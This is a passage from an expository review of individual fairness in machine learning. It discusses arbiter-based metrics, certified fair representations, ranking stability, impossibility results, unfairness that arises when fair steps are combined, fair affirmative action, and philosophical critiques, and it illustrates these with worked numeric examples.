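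To check for unconscious bias, Ilvento suggests asking an arbiter whether a sensitive attribute should affect a particular judgment. If the arbiter says no, other arbiters judge the same case with that attribute removed or changed, and a different answer signals a problem. The check is limited because proxies for the attribute remain in the record and some judgments need sensitive information. Arbiters may also need facts that the file lacks, such as whether a year away from school followed an illness or a suspension.

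When arbiters disagree, someone must choose how to combine their answers. For small differences, Ilvento proposes taking the smallest distance that any arbiter gives. If one arbiter puts applicants A and B 0.1 apart and another puts them 0.4 apart, B's chance in the worked example is then 0.9 instead of 0.6. This lets any single arbiter block a distinction between people. With a large and varied panel, most distances could shrink towards zero, and the rule would have to treat nearly everyone alike. If the largest distance were used instead, a single arbiter could justify unequal treatment.

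Mukherjee and colleagues assume that people agree about fairness more often than they disagree, and want the distance to encode only the points of agreement. That seems right for names on a CV, but is much less clear for the quantile links on COMPAS, where people disagree about whether differences in recorded outcomes are deserved.

Ilvento welcomes some disagreement and would distrust a system that never produced any. Arguments about a specific pair of people may be easier to settle than arguments about abstract principles, and they are easier to follow than the learned distance itself. With 20 attributes, a Mahalanobis distance has 210 weights. Publishing them would technically meet the demand for a public distance, but most people couldn't discuss them.

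The choice of arbiters remains a political question. Ilvento asks whether historically disadvantaged groups should appoint some of them, and whether prospective arbiters should have to pass a test for bias, but leaves both questions to policymakers. The method learns a separate distance for each arbiter, so an institution can correct a bad choice by adding or removing an arbiter without starting again. Where society has no shared view of who is similar, Ilvento thinks a fair procedure may be better than a distance.

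## What later decision steps can undo

A good measure of distance between people protects them only if it still constrains the final decision. Lahoti and colleagues treat individual fairness as a property of a dataset, somewhat like privacy, which an engineer can secure by rewriting the records. The comparison holds for random outcomes under the 2012 definition, but iFair gives each person fixed numbers, and a later step can make a small difference between two people's numbers arbitrarily large.

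### How far a later model can widen a gap

Suppose a downstream model f can change its score by at most L for each unit of distance between representations. For two people with representations z and z′,

|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ L ‖z − z′‖.

If two candidates' representations differ by 0.02 and L = 20, their scores can differ by 0.4, so one candidate may score 0.3 and the other 0.7. In the earlier example with two prototypes, iFair's rewriting could also increase the distance between two records by a factor of up to 1.41, so a gap of 0.02 in the original records would allow a score gap of about 0.57.

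The value of L depends on the model. For a weighted sum, it is the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + w₂² + …). Logistic regression converts such a sum into a probability using a curve whose slope is at most one quarter, so its L is at most a quarter of that length. In a neural network, L can be as large as the product of the layers' own L values, so three layers that can each double a distance allow an L of up to 8.

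Whoever trains the model controls L, and nothing in ordinary training keeps it small. If a rewriting method shrank every distance to a tenth, linear regression would fit weights ten times as large and reproduce the old scores exactly. A penalty on large weights would counteract this, but the protection would then come partly from the downstream model.

A cut-off has no finite L. If an employer invites everyone who scores above 0.5, candidates with 0.501 and 0.499 get opposite results, and bringing their representations closer together doesn't help unless both scores land on the same side of 0.5. The employer could first add a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to each score, though few do. The two candidates' chances of an invitation would then be 50.5 and 49.5 percent, as in the straight-line lottery that Goldberg and colleagues propose.

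In a ranking, the damage also depends on the other candidates' scores. Suppose 1,000 candidates have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.6. Two candidates whose scores differ by 0.005 have about 50 others between them, so one may be at rank 5 and the other at rank 55. By the weights in NDCG, the candidate at rank 5 gets 39 percent of the attention that rank 1 gets, and the candidate at rank 55 gets 17 percent.

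### Certifying the representation and the classifier together

One remedy is to check the classifier as well. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) introduces LCIFR, a method that can prove for a given person that everyone similar to them gets the same label.

Similarity here is a yes-or-no rule instead of a distance. In one version, two people are similar if each numerical attribute differs by at most 0.3 standard deviations and their categories match, except those the rule ignores, such as race. In the census income data, 0.3 standard deviations of age is about four years. A regulator can write such a rule in plain logic that anyone can read.

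The party that prepares the data trains a neural network to rewrite the records. Training alternates between searching for a similar person whose representation is too far away and adjusting the network to bring that representation closer. This usually keeps the representations of similar people close together but doesn't guarantee it, so a second step computes, for each person, the largest difference ε in any coordinate between their representation and that of any similar person. There are infinitely many possible similar people, but this step can find ε exactly by solving a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

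The decision-maker receives the representation and ε, and must then prove that its classifier gives the same label everywhere in a box that extends ε in each direction around the representation. If the proof succeeds, the person has a certificate. The decision-maker never needs to see the original record or the similarity rule.

The table compares LCIFR with ordinary training under the rule above. The ignored categories were gender in the census and German credit data, race in COMPAS, each community's state in the Crime data, age and gender in the health insurance data, and race and gender in the law student data.

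| Data | Accuracy, ordinary → LCIFR | Accuracy of always predicting the commoner label | People certified, ordinary → LCIFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 83.3% → 81.3% | 75.4% | 47.5% → 97.6% |
| COMPAS | 65.6% → 63.7% | 55.6% | 30.9% → 75.6% |
| Crime | 84.4% → 81.5% | 50.4% | 6.2% → 63.3% |
| German credit | 76.0% → 70.0% | 71.0% | 68.0% → 95.5% |
| Health | 80.7% → 80.7% | 68.0% | 24.7% → 97.3% |
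| Law school | 84.4% → 84.5% | 73.7% | 11.6% → 28.9% |

The health result is excellent, with nearly everyone certified and no loss of accuracy. The German credit result is less impressive because the certified classifier is slightly less accurate than one that approves everybody. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer would be certified for every applicant, so the certification rates in the last column mean little without the accuracy figures in the column before it. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge this and report that putting too much weight on fairness makes the classifier tend to predict the majority label.

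Certificates also tend to be missing near the cut-off, where people need them most. Under this rule, a chain of small steps can link a strong applicant to a weak one with the same categories. If every record along the chain had a certificate, each would get the same decision as the next, so the strong and weak applicants would also get the same decision. Any classifier that separates them must therefore leave some records near its cut-off uncertified. When only categories such as gender could vary, no such chains existed, and LCIFR certified 100 percent of people on four of the six datasets.

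The share of people certified also depends on the later model and how it is trained. Training logistic regression to resist small changes in the representation raised the share by at most about 7 points. With a small neural network on the health data, the same kind of training raised it from 34 to 70.8 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.6 percent. So two companies could use the same representation and end up with very different numbers of certified people.

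Ruoss and colleagues also tested whether a representation could serve tasks that its makers had not planned for. They trained it on the health data to predict a mortality index, then used it to predict five groups of medical conditions. Between 86.1 and 98.4 percent of people got certificates, depending on the task. But the highest figure came from a classifier that was 72.4 percent accurate, when always predicting that the condition was absent would have been 72.5 percent accurate. The lowest figure came from the task where the classifier did best compared with always guessing the more common label.

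#### From tables to photographs

A rule about columns doesn't work for photographs, because two pictures of similar people may have no pixels in common. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) solves this with Glow, a generative model that converts a picture into a list of numbers and back without loss. The paper's method, LASSI, averages these lists separately for pictures with and without an attribute, such as pale skin. The difference between the two averages gives a direction a. LASSI treats people as similar to a person with list z if their lists equal z + t·a for some t from −1 to 1. In the pale skin example, converting these lists back into pictures shows what looks like the same person with gradually lighter or darker skin.

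Exact proofs take too long for networks of this size, so LASSI uses random sampling. It adds noise to t many times and finds a small ball that contains at least half of the resulting representations. From this ball it derives a radius within which the smoothed representations of all similar pictures must lie. It then adds noise to the representation, takes the classifier's most frequent label, and derives a second radius within which that label cannot change. If the second radius is larger, LASSI issues a certificate for that person. The certificate can be wrong with a small probability that the user sets in advance.

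The main tests used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, with certificates computed for a sample of 312. In smile detection with skin tone as the sensitive attribute, LASSI raised the share of people certified from 0.6 to 98.0 percent, while accuracy fell from 86.3 to 85.9 percent. When skin tone, age and hair colour varied together, the share rose from 0 to 86.5 percent. On FairFace, a collection balanced by race, LASSI certified 95.0 percent of people when the task was to tell whether someone was over 30, but only 65.9 percent when the task was to choose among nine age groups.

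These gains depend on how the direction is computed. Peychev and colleagues also tried a direction taken from a classifier that detects the attribute. With that direction, ordinary training certified 34.0 percent of people for skin tone, and adding artificial variants of each picture to the training data raised this to 90.3 percent. LASSI still did best, at 98.8 percent, but by a much smaller margin.

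A low certified share means that the proof failed for many people, some of whom the classifier may still have treated fairly. The certificates cover only the variations that Glow can produce. Peychev and colleagues warn that some people a human would consider similar may not be on the line, so a certificate may not hold in the real world.

### Training the ranker to be stable

Certificates for a label do not cover ranks. *Individually Fair Ranking* (Bower, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) therefore applies fairness to the ranker itself. Its condition compares whole lists of candidates and requires the ranking to stay the same if every candidate's gender is switched.

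The SenSTIR method needs a distance between two lists of candidates. It starts with a distance between individuals that ignores sensitive information, then pairs the candidates in one list with those in the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. That average, called an optimal transport distance, is the distance between the lists. Two lists that differ only in ways the individual distance ignores are at distance zero.

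Training maximises U − ρR, where U is the utility of the ranking, measured by NDCG, and the user chooses ρ. The penalty R is the largest average change in scores that altering the candidate lists could cause, if the altered lists are on average at most ε away from the originals. The algorithm repeatedly searches for the alterations that change the scores most and adjusts the ranker to reduce their effect.

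Bower and colleagues prove that a low penalty in training implies a low penalty on new lists if there are enough training lists. With probability at least 1 − t, the two penalties differ by at most

48(J + D_X D_Y/ε)/√n + D_Y √(ln(2/t)/(2n)) + D_Y η/ε,

where n is the number of training lists and J measures how flexible the ranker is. D_X and D_Y are the largest possible distances between two candidates and between two sets of scores, and η is the largest error in the learned distance between candidates.

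More data doesn't shrink the last term, so it can't correct a wrong distance. The first term does shrink, but very slowly. In the largest experiment, n was 33,060 and ε was 0.01. If D_X and D_Y are both 1, the first term is at least 26, although the penalty can never exceed 1. The theorem therefore gives no usable guarantee at that scale, and mainly shows that the approach is sound in principle. Even a tight bound would apply to an average over lists, unlike the certificates, which apply to individual people.

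The experiments are more encouraging. In one, Bower and colleagues drew lists of ten people from the German credit data, with about four creditworthy people in each. They switched everyone's gender and used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings before and after. With a strong enough penalty, SenSTIR reached a tau of 1, meaning that the order did not change, and NDCG stayed relatively high. This is notable because the distance was built to ignore not gender but age and the combination of other columns that best predicted age.

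Bower and colleagues also tried removing age information from the records before ordinary training, which is closer to what iFair does. The resulting rankings were less stable when gender changed than those of a ranker with no fairness step. The researchers suggest that without age, the model relied more heavily on gender. Removing information about one attribute can therefore make a downstream model less fair with respect to another.

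On synthetic data, a comparison method that equalises exposure between groups met its group criterion but was less stable than the ordinary ranker. At the same NDCG, SenSTIR usually did better than this method even on group exposure. However, SenSTIR produces one ranker for one task, so it gives up the main attraction of a representation, which is that it can be reused across tasks.

### Protected attributes that a weak test misses

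A downstream model can also recover the protected attribute from the representation, even when the logistic regression that iFair's developers used to test for this cannot. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. Half of the women have (0, 0) and the other half (1, 1), while half of the men have (0, 1) and the other half (1, 0). A logistic regression fitted to these data gives both numbers a weight of zero and does no better than guessing, but a decision tree or a small neural network can learn to check whether the two numbers are equal, which reveals everyone's gender.

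A failed attempt to predict gender is therefore evidence only about the predictor used. In *Provably Fair Representations*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) make this objection to the field's earlier experiments. They add that a company interested only in accuracy may have a perverse incentive to test with a weak predictor, because this makes the representation look fair.

They also show how much is at stake. Take the best possible predictor of group membership from the representation, and let B be the average of its error rates for the two groups. For any yes-or-no decision based on the representation,

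gap in acceptance rates ≤ 1 − 2B.

If the best predictor of gender is wrong 40 percent of the time for each group, no decision rule can accept one group at a rate more than 20 percentage points above the other's. A decision-maker could reach this limit by using that predictor as the decision rule. In practice nobody knows the best predictor, so a test can only show a minimum value for the limit. For example, if logistic regression is wrong 40 percent of the time, the limit is at least 20 points, but if a neural network is wrong only 20 percent of the time, the limit is at least 60.

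A small gap in percentage points can also hide a large ratio, which matters when an employer selects few people. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 20 applicants, 19 men and one woman, have representations typical of men. Among the remaining applicants, men and women are nearly evenly mixed in the representation, so gender is very hard to predict overall. An employer that invites only those 20 invites 1.9 percent of the men and 0.1 percent of the women. The gap is 1.8 points, but the men's rate is 19 times the women's. McNamara and colleagues give a separate bound for the ratio, which depends on the point in the representation where the mix of men and women is most uneven, rather than on the average error.

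The guarantee for individual fairness is weaker. Suppose a decision rule is fair on the original records, and rewriting moves at most 10 percent of them by more than 0.05. When the same rule is applied to the rewritten records, at most 20 percent of pairs break the Lipschitz condition by more than 0.1. So a fair rule stays mostly fair after the rewriting, but the user can still choose an unfair one.

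### What no general-purpose representation can promise

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no cleaned representation can make every classification algorithm satisfy group fairness. Zemel and colleagues had hoped that a cleaned representation would make any classification algorithm fair.

The first result concerns statistical parity when the applicants change. For any rule that accepts some people and rejects others, there is a pool of applicants in which it accepts everyone from one group and nobody from the other. If the rule accepts everyone with a high score, for example, this happens when everyone in one group has a high score and everyone in the other has a low one. A representation that permits any such rule therefore can't guarantee parity for every pool, and only one that makes everybody identical could.

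The extreme pool is contrived, but smaller shifts are common. Lechner and colleagues give the example of a representation built on data from 10,000 people in one group and 20,000 in the other, then used at a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. They accept that parity is achievable if the designer knows the population in advance and it stays fixed, but doubt this is realistic across many tasks.

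The second result holds even for a fixed population. Suppose a representation allows perfect predictions for two different tasks, such as who will repay a loan and who will finish a degree. A hostile lender could then use the degree prediction to decide on loans. The representation can guarantee equalized odds however it is used only if the degree prediction has equal error rates across groups when used to decide on loans, and the loan prediction has equal error rates across groups when used to decide on admissions. Lechner and colleagues prove that both conditions can hold only if the groups repay at equal rates and finish their degrees at equal rates.

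These proofs require the guarantee to hold against every possible user, but few real users are as hostile as the worst case. *Fair Representation* (2021) gives a more optimistic result, showing that a representation can approximately guarantee several group fairness measures for unknown tasks. But it can satisfy all seven of the paper's measures exactly only when those measures don't already conflict with one another.

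Individual fairness, which Lechner and colleagues' proofs do not cover, has a related difficulty because similarity depends on the task. Suppose two applicants differ only in programming skill, so that they are 0.05 apart for a teaching job and 0.8 apart for a programming job. If a representation puts them 0.05 apart, it protects them when they apply to teach, but a model with L = 1 can hardly distinguish them when they apply as programmers. If it puts them 0.8 apart, the school's model can treat them very differently. iFair learns a single distance for the whole dataset, so that distance must be wrong for at least one of the jobs.

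### Fair steps that combine unfairly

Even if every decision step satisfies the Lipschitz condition, the whole process may not. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) begins its study of this problem with advertising. Suppose an employer tries to show a job advertisement to two equally qualified people, each with a probability of 0.6. A seller of household goods bids for the same space and wins whenever it bids. It bids for the first person with a probability of 0.8 and for the second with a probability of 0.3. This difference is fair by the seller's own standards because the two people have different shopping habits.

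The first person sees the job advertisement with a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and the second with 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Their distance for the job is zero, so these probabilities should be equal. Dwork and Ilvento prove that such cases exist for any two tasks with non-trivial distances, whatever rule is used to choose between competing bids. They propose drawing one advertiser at random first and letting only that one decide. If each advertiser is drawn half the time, both people see the job advertisement with a probability of 0.3, but the space stays empty more often.

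Several decisions on the same task can also be unfair in combination even if each is fair on its own. Suppose two applicants are 0.1 apart, and every employer invites one with a probability of 0.2 and the other with 0.3. If both apply to five employers that decide independently, their probabilities of getting at least one interview are 0.67 and 0.83, a gap of 0.16, which exceeds the distance between them. With twenty employers, the probabilities are 0.988 and 0.999, and the gap almost disappears. Dwork and Ilvento show that adding another fair employer preserves fairness if everyone already has at least an even chance of one success and the new employer also gives everyone at least an even chance. Applicants for desirable jobs rarely have chances that high.

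A fixed number of places creates a further problem, because each person accepted takes a place that another could have had. If an employer considers people in the order they apply, those with friends in the company may hear of the job first and take the places. Dwork and Ilvento prove that it is fair to shuffle the applicants and then apply a fair rule to each in turn, with some care at the end of the list. But if applicants arrive one at a time in an order that someone could manipulate, and the employer doesn't know how many will come, no selection method is fair.

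#### A shortlist followed by an interview

Most hiring has at least two stages, and the second depends on who got through the first. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that two stages that are each fair can together produce an arbitrarily unfair result.

Suppose Anna and Ben are equally good, Sam is much stronger than both and Will is much weaker. The distance between Anna and Ben is 0, and each of them is 0.8 from both Sam and Will. The employer draws one of two shortlists, Anna with Sam or Ben with Will, each with probability 0.5. All four applicants have the same chance of being shortlisted, so the first stage is fair. After the interviews, the employer hires the stronger candidate with probability 0.9 and the weaker one with probability 0.1. These probabilities differ by 0.8, the most their distance allows, so the second stage is fair too.

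| Applicant | Chance of the shortlist | Chance of the job once on it | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Sam | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Will | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Ben is nine times as likely as Anna to get the job, although they are equally good. An auditor who checked each stage separately would find nothing wrong. An employer could cause this deliberately by always placing women next to stronger men, but a well-meaning employer can also cause it. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan give the example of a company that always puts members of a minority on a team with a mentor and later promotes the team's best performer.

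The employer can prevent this by choosing the shortlist so that similar people have similar competitors as well as similar chances of being on it. If the employer draws one of the six possible pairs with equal probability and tosses a coin when both Anna and Ben are on the shortlist, Anna and Ben each have a 0.25 probability of getting the job. More generally, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan require that replacing one person on a shortlist with a similar person hardly changes the shortlist's probability. The overall result is then fair for any second stage in which such a replacement also hardly changes how people are treated. The people who design the first stage need to know that the interview procedure has this property, but not exactly how it works.

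What counts as fair also depends on when people compare their chances. Suppose two applicants are 0.1 apart, so their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Each has a 10 percent chance of being hired. If hired, one has a 90 percent chance of promotion and the other 10 percent. Before hiring, their chances of eventually being promoted are 9 and 1 percent, a gap of 8 points, which is within the limit. After both are offered jobs, the gap is 80 points. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan suggest that comparing chances before the first decision may be enough when an interview immediately follows the shortlist, but that comparing them afterward matters more for bonuses and promotions that come long after hiring.

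## Individual fairness, group fairness and the ethical objections

A rule can satisfy the Lipschitz condition and still accept far more men than women, because the condition allows different outcomes for people who differ. Dwork and colleagues worked out how large the gap in outcomes between two groups can become and proposed a way to close it. Whether to close it is a moral question, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much individual fairness helps answer it.

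### When individual fairness brings parity

The size of the gap depends on the earthmover distance between the groups. Picture each group as a heap of earth spread over the possible kinds of applicant. Moving earth from kind x to kind y costs the amount moved times d(x, y), and the earthmover distance is the lowest total cost of turning one heap into the other. For groups S and T,

d_EM(S, T) = the minimum of Σ_x Σ_y h(x, y) d(x, y),

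where h(x, y) is the share moved from x to y. The shares leaving x must add up to the share of S found at x, and the shares arriving at y must add up to the share of T found at y. If the groups are equally large, this is the smallest average distance that anyone can achieve by pairing off their members.

Dwork and colleagues prove that no rule satisfying the Lipschitz condition with total variation can produce a gap in acceptance rates larger than the earthmover distance between the groups, provided that d obeys the triangle inequality. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap such a rule can produce equals the earthmover distance. Individual fairness therefore guarantees approximate statistical parity exactly when that distance is small.

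The first half of the proof pairs members of the two groups so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. The chances of the two people in each pair differ by at most the distance between them, so the groups' average chances differ by at most the average distance. The second half shows that some rule reaches this limit, which follows from a standard result about linear programs.

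In the simplest case, every woman is 0.3 away from every man. Any pairing of women with men then has an average distance of 0.3, so the earthmover distance is 0.3 and acceptance rates may differ by up to that much. If everyone within a group has the same chance of acceptance, a rule that accepts 65 percent of men and 35 percent of women satisfies the condition, and so does one that accepts 30 percent of men and no women. A selective employer can therefore exclude a group completely even when the earthmover distance is small.

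The relative distance, which compares ratios, prevents this. In the same case, it keeps the men's rate below 1.35 times the women's, and the largest possible gap is about 0.15. In general, Dwork and colleagues give only an upper limit for the relative distance and leave the exact value as an open question.

The theorem also explains when iFair can be expected to help groups. The method's target distance ignores gender, so the earthmover distance between women and men depends only on how their permitted attributes are distributed. That distance is zero if both groups have the same mix of experience and education, but if men have more recorded experience, preserving the distances between individuals preserves that difference too. The theorem does not cover iFair's results directly, because later models need not satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Lahoti and colleagues accept that the benefit to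 groups depends on the data, and recommend additional steps where the law requires parity.

### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues use a lending example to show what can go wrong with and without parity. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to a protected group, and the distance metric divides all 1,000 into two clusters, roughly by credit score. The lower cluster contains 90 protected people and 90 others, and the upper one contains 10 protected people and 810 others. A lender shows a good loan offer to the upper cluster and a worse one to the lower. The individual fairness condition permits this, although only 10 percent of the protected group see the good offer, compared with 90 percent of everyone else.

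A hostile lender could even replace the worse offer with a message designed to drive customers away. It would lose 90 percent of the protected group and only 10 percent of everyone else.

Requiring parity on top of the full Lipschitz condition doesn't work well either. If the whole protected group were in the lower cluster, the lender would have to treat the others in that cluster like them, and then treat the upper cluster the same way to equalise the rates. Everyone would get the same chances, regardless of credit score.

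The solution that Dwork and colleagues call "fair affirmative action" keeps parity, and it keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group. Between the groups, it relaxes the condition but tries to disturb it as little as possible. The procedure has three steps:

1. Match each protected person with a lottery over members of the other group. Together, the lotteries must cover the other group evenly, and similar protected people must get similar lotteries. Among the matchings that meet these requirements, choose the one with the smallest average distance.
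2. Solve the linear program for the other group alone, with losses that also take account of the protected people matched to each member.
3. Give each protected person the average of their matches' chances, weighted by the lottery.

In an invented example, two women, Ada and Bea, have scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and two men, Carl and Dan, have scores of 0.4 and 0.8. The distance between any two people is the difference in their scores, so pairing Ada with Carl and Bea with Dan gives an earthmover distance of 0.2.

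| Applicant | Score | Chance under an ordinary fair rule | Chance under fair affirmative action | Chance after adding 0.2 to women's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Bea | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Carl | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Dan | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Women's average | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Men's average | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The ordinary rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every pair, and its gap of 0.2 between the groups is the largest that the theorem allows. Fair affirmative action closes the gap. Ada's lottery gives Carl a weight of 0.7 and Dan 0.3, while Bea's gives Carl 0.3 and Dan 0.7. Matching Ada only with Carl and Bea only with Dan would violate the Lipschitz condition, because Ada and Bea are only 0.4 apart and their lotteries may not differ by more than that.

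Only Bea and Carl now break the condition, because they are 0.2 apart but their chances differ by 0.28. Each protected person's largest violation is the most by which the difference in chances between them and any member of the other group exceeds the distance between the two. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average of these largest violations is no larger than the average matching distance, which is 0.26 here.

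Carl may still object that Ada has a better chance than he does with half his score. The procedure also makes the score matter less for women than for men, since the women's chances differ by 0.16 and the men's by 0.40. Both effects come from the requirement that similar women get similar lotteries.

Dwork and colleagues also describe the option in the last column, which replaces the distance with one that brings the groups together but stays as close as possible to the original. Adding 0.2 to the women's scores makes Ada equal to Carl and Bea equal to Dan, so the Lipschitz condition now produces parity and no pair violates it. The argument for this is that recorded scores can miss potential that people lacked the resources to develop. PFR uses the same idea when it links people in the same quantile of different groups.

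### Adding a quota to iFair

Lahoti and colleagues tried a simpler combination on the Xing and Airbnb data. They ranked candidates with iFair's representations, passed the result to FA\*IR and raised the minimum share p step by step. They report that the combination can reach any required share of protected candidates while keeping the representation's individual fairness.

The pool of candidates limits the share of protected candidates that FA\*IR can reach. Even with the target share p set to 0.9, FA\*IR without iFair filled just under half of the top-ten places on Xing with protected candidates, presumably because many searches had too few of them. When FA\*IR is applied after iFair, utility has also already been reduced by iFair before FA\*IR moves anyone.

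The claim about individual fairness is true of the representation but not necessarily of the ranking, because FA\*IR may place a woman well above a man with the same score to meet its minimum number of women. On Xing, the consistency score would barely reflect this, because iFair's predicted scores there were probably almost equal, and any scores interpolated between them would be too.

### Methods that pursue both goals

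Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, give a general argument for why adjusting a model's predictions afterwards to achieve group parity creates unequal treatment. If the predictions differ between groups, the adjustment must depend on group membership to remove the difference. Some people with identical permitted attributes and identical original predictions must then get different results. Because the distance between these people is zero, this violates the Lipschitz condition, however large its constant.

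This argument assumes that the distance ignores group membership. Under the adjusted distance in the table, Ada and Carl are equals, so individual fairness requires giving them the same chance. The proof therefore shows that parity conflicts with one type of distance.

Their review covers sixteen works that deal with both kinds of fairness, including LFR and the original paper by Dwork and colleagues. The most common approach is to train a model on a sum of three terms,

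prediction loss + λ_G × group unfairness + λ_I × individual unfairness,

where the user chooses the two multipliers. Changing them shows how much of one goal must be given up for the other, but Benítez-Peña and colleagues found little guidance on which balance to choose or how to bring it into line with the law.

The evidence for these methods is also narrow. Nine of the sixteen works use the Census income data, and the COMPAS and German credit data appear almost as often. Only 56 percent have public code, and just one systematically analyses the trade-off between computation, fairness and accuracy. Most of the methods also need everyone's protected attributes during training, which many organisations don't have. Benítez-Peña and colleagues reasonably consider the field to be at an early stage. An employer that wants both kinds of fairness can find software that balances them, but no tested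 basis for choosing one balance over another.

### Whether the record can be trusted

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argue in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) that the right balance depends on a belief about the data. They distinguish people's true qualities from the recorded ones. A college may care about perseverance, for example, but have only a questionnaire meant to measure it. They call the true qualities, with the correct distances between people, the construct space. They define fairness in that space, requiring similar outcomes for people who are truly similar, but an algorithm has only the records.

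One possible belief is that "what you see is what you get", meaning that the true and recorded distances between any two people differ by at most a small amount, such as 0.01. A rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition on the records can then exceed the true limit by at most that amount. iFair makes this assumption and takes the recorded distance on the permitted attributes as its target.

Without that assumption, individual fairness on the records does not guarantee that equally able candidates are treated alike. Suppose a biased test lowered every woman's score by 0.2 in the example above. Ada and Carl are then equally able, but the ordinary rule gives them chances of 0.4 and 0.6. The rule still satisfies individual fairness on the records because the distances between candidates are calculated from the biased scores.

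The rival belief, which Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal", is that groups have similar abilities on the whole, so differences between their records are a sign of bias. On this view, equalising acceptance rates corrects a measurement error. But if the records were accurate, it would favour Ada over better-qualified people.

This framework helps identify what two people disagree about, but nobody can observe the construct space, so the data alone can't show which belief is true. Someone may also take a position in between, such as trusting comparisons within a group but not between groups, as in fair affirmative action, or trusting work experience but not test scores.

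A more serious difficulty is that a record can be accurate and still reflect an injustice. A student from a bad school may really know less mathematics at eighteen, and an exam may measure this correctly. Friedler and colleagues begin a reply by asking at what point in a person's life a college should measure ability. If the college wants to measure what students could have learned with equal schooling, the exam measures the wrong thing. But choosing which construct to measure is a moral decision, made before anyone asks whether the data are accurate.

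### Whether the two kinds of fairness conflict

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, starts from the same two beliefs and concludes that the conflict is largely apparent. Either belief can be expressed through an individual measure or a group measure:

| Belief about differences between groups | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| They result from personal choices | Distance on the recorded attributes | Equal calibration |
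| They result from unjust structures | Distance adjusted for group membership | Statistical parity |

Equal calibration means a predicted probability is equally reliable for every group. If a lender estimates that some women and some men have an 80 percent chance of repaying, about 80 percent of each of these two sets of people should repay.

In one of Binns's examples, a college concludes that adversity lowers SAT scores in one group by 100 points on average. It can aim for parity between groups, or it can treat an applicant from that group who scored 1500 as similar to an applicant from outside it who scored 1600. In another example, a bank discovers that its clerks were more lenient about late repayments by men. Whether the bank adjusts the women's records or equalises approval rates, a man may complain that a "less qualified" woman got his loan. Individual fairness was supposed to prevent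 such complaints, but it does so only if the measure of distance between applicants is left unadjusted. Binns argues that disputes that appear to be about fairness measures are really about why the groups differ.

Binns also questions the word "individual". In law and philosophy, treating people as individuals means judging each case on its own facts, including those that no rule foresaw. A model that satisfies individual fairness still gives the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded attributes. It also still generalises from earlier people, although it does so in smaller groups.

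Friedler and colleagues took the opposite view in their 2021 article *The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, writing that the two notions reflect fundamentally different goals. A formal difference between the notions supports this view. Ben-David and colleagues argue that any failure of individual fairness should be provable from a finite set of cases. Two applicants with nearly identical records and very different chances of acceptance are enough to prove a violation, whereas a single pair can't show that a rule accepts women and men at different rates. This difference matters to anyone who wants to contest a decision, whatever they believe about the causes of inequality.

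Agreement on the causes doesn't make the measures equivalent either. Suppose everyone accepts an adjustment that leaves two women with scores of 0.3 and 0.9 and two men with 0.5 and 0.7. Both groups average 0.6, but the earthmover distance between them is still 0.2. A rule can satisfy individual fairness for every pair under the adjusted distance and still accept one group more often.

Binns is right that neither measure belongs to one moral outlook, and that comparing parity with an unadjusted distance mixes two disagreements. But an organisation still has to agree on which differences people are responsible for, which Binns admits is empirically and politically difficult.

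### Whether similar treatment is enough

The philosopher Will Fleisher accepts that individual fairness is useful but denies that it defines fairness. The example of the college that rejects everybody comes from his *What's fair about individual fairness*. He also describes a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and treats similar people similarly. Its makers then raise everyone's score by the same large amount. The differences between scores stay the same, so the system still meets the condition of individual fairness, but every defendant now looks more dangerous for no reason. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) goes further, proving that predicted scores can be manipulated within the condition and arguing that the condition is very weak for some distances.

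Defenders could reply that these systems are inaccurate or harmful but not unfair. Fleisher answers that if a rejected applicant called the treatment unfair, nobody would feel the need to correct them. A better defence is that the objection applies to group measures too. A college that rejects everyone has equal acceptance and error rates across groups, so it satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer group fairness.

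Similar treatment may not be necessary for fairness. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preference-Informed Fairness* that people can want different things, and that a rule requiring similar outcomes may leave the people it should protect with outcomes they like less. Suppose two equally qualified nurses apply to a hospital, and one wants night shifts while the other wants day shifts. Giving each nurse the shifts they want violates the Lipschitz condition, though neither would want to swap.

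Fleisher's deeper objection is that choosing the distance requires the moral judgments it was meant to supply. He compares two universities. The first trains a model on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The model predicts success well, because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The second adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores because they have less access to test preparation and the test may be biased, so it treats a Black applicant with 1250 points as similar to a white applicant with 1400. For each university, one could define a distance under which its decisions satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Deciding which distance is acceptable requires already knowing which use of race is fair.

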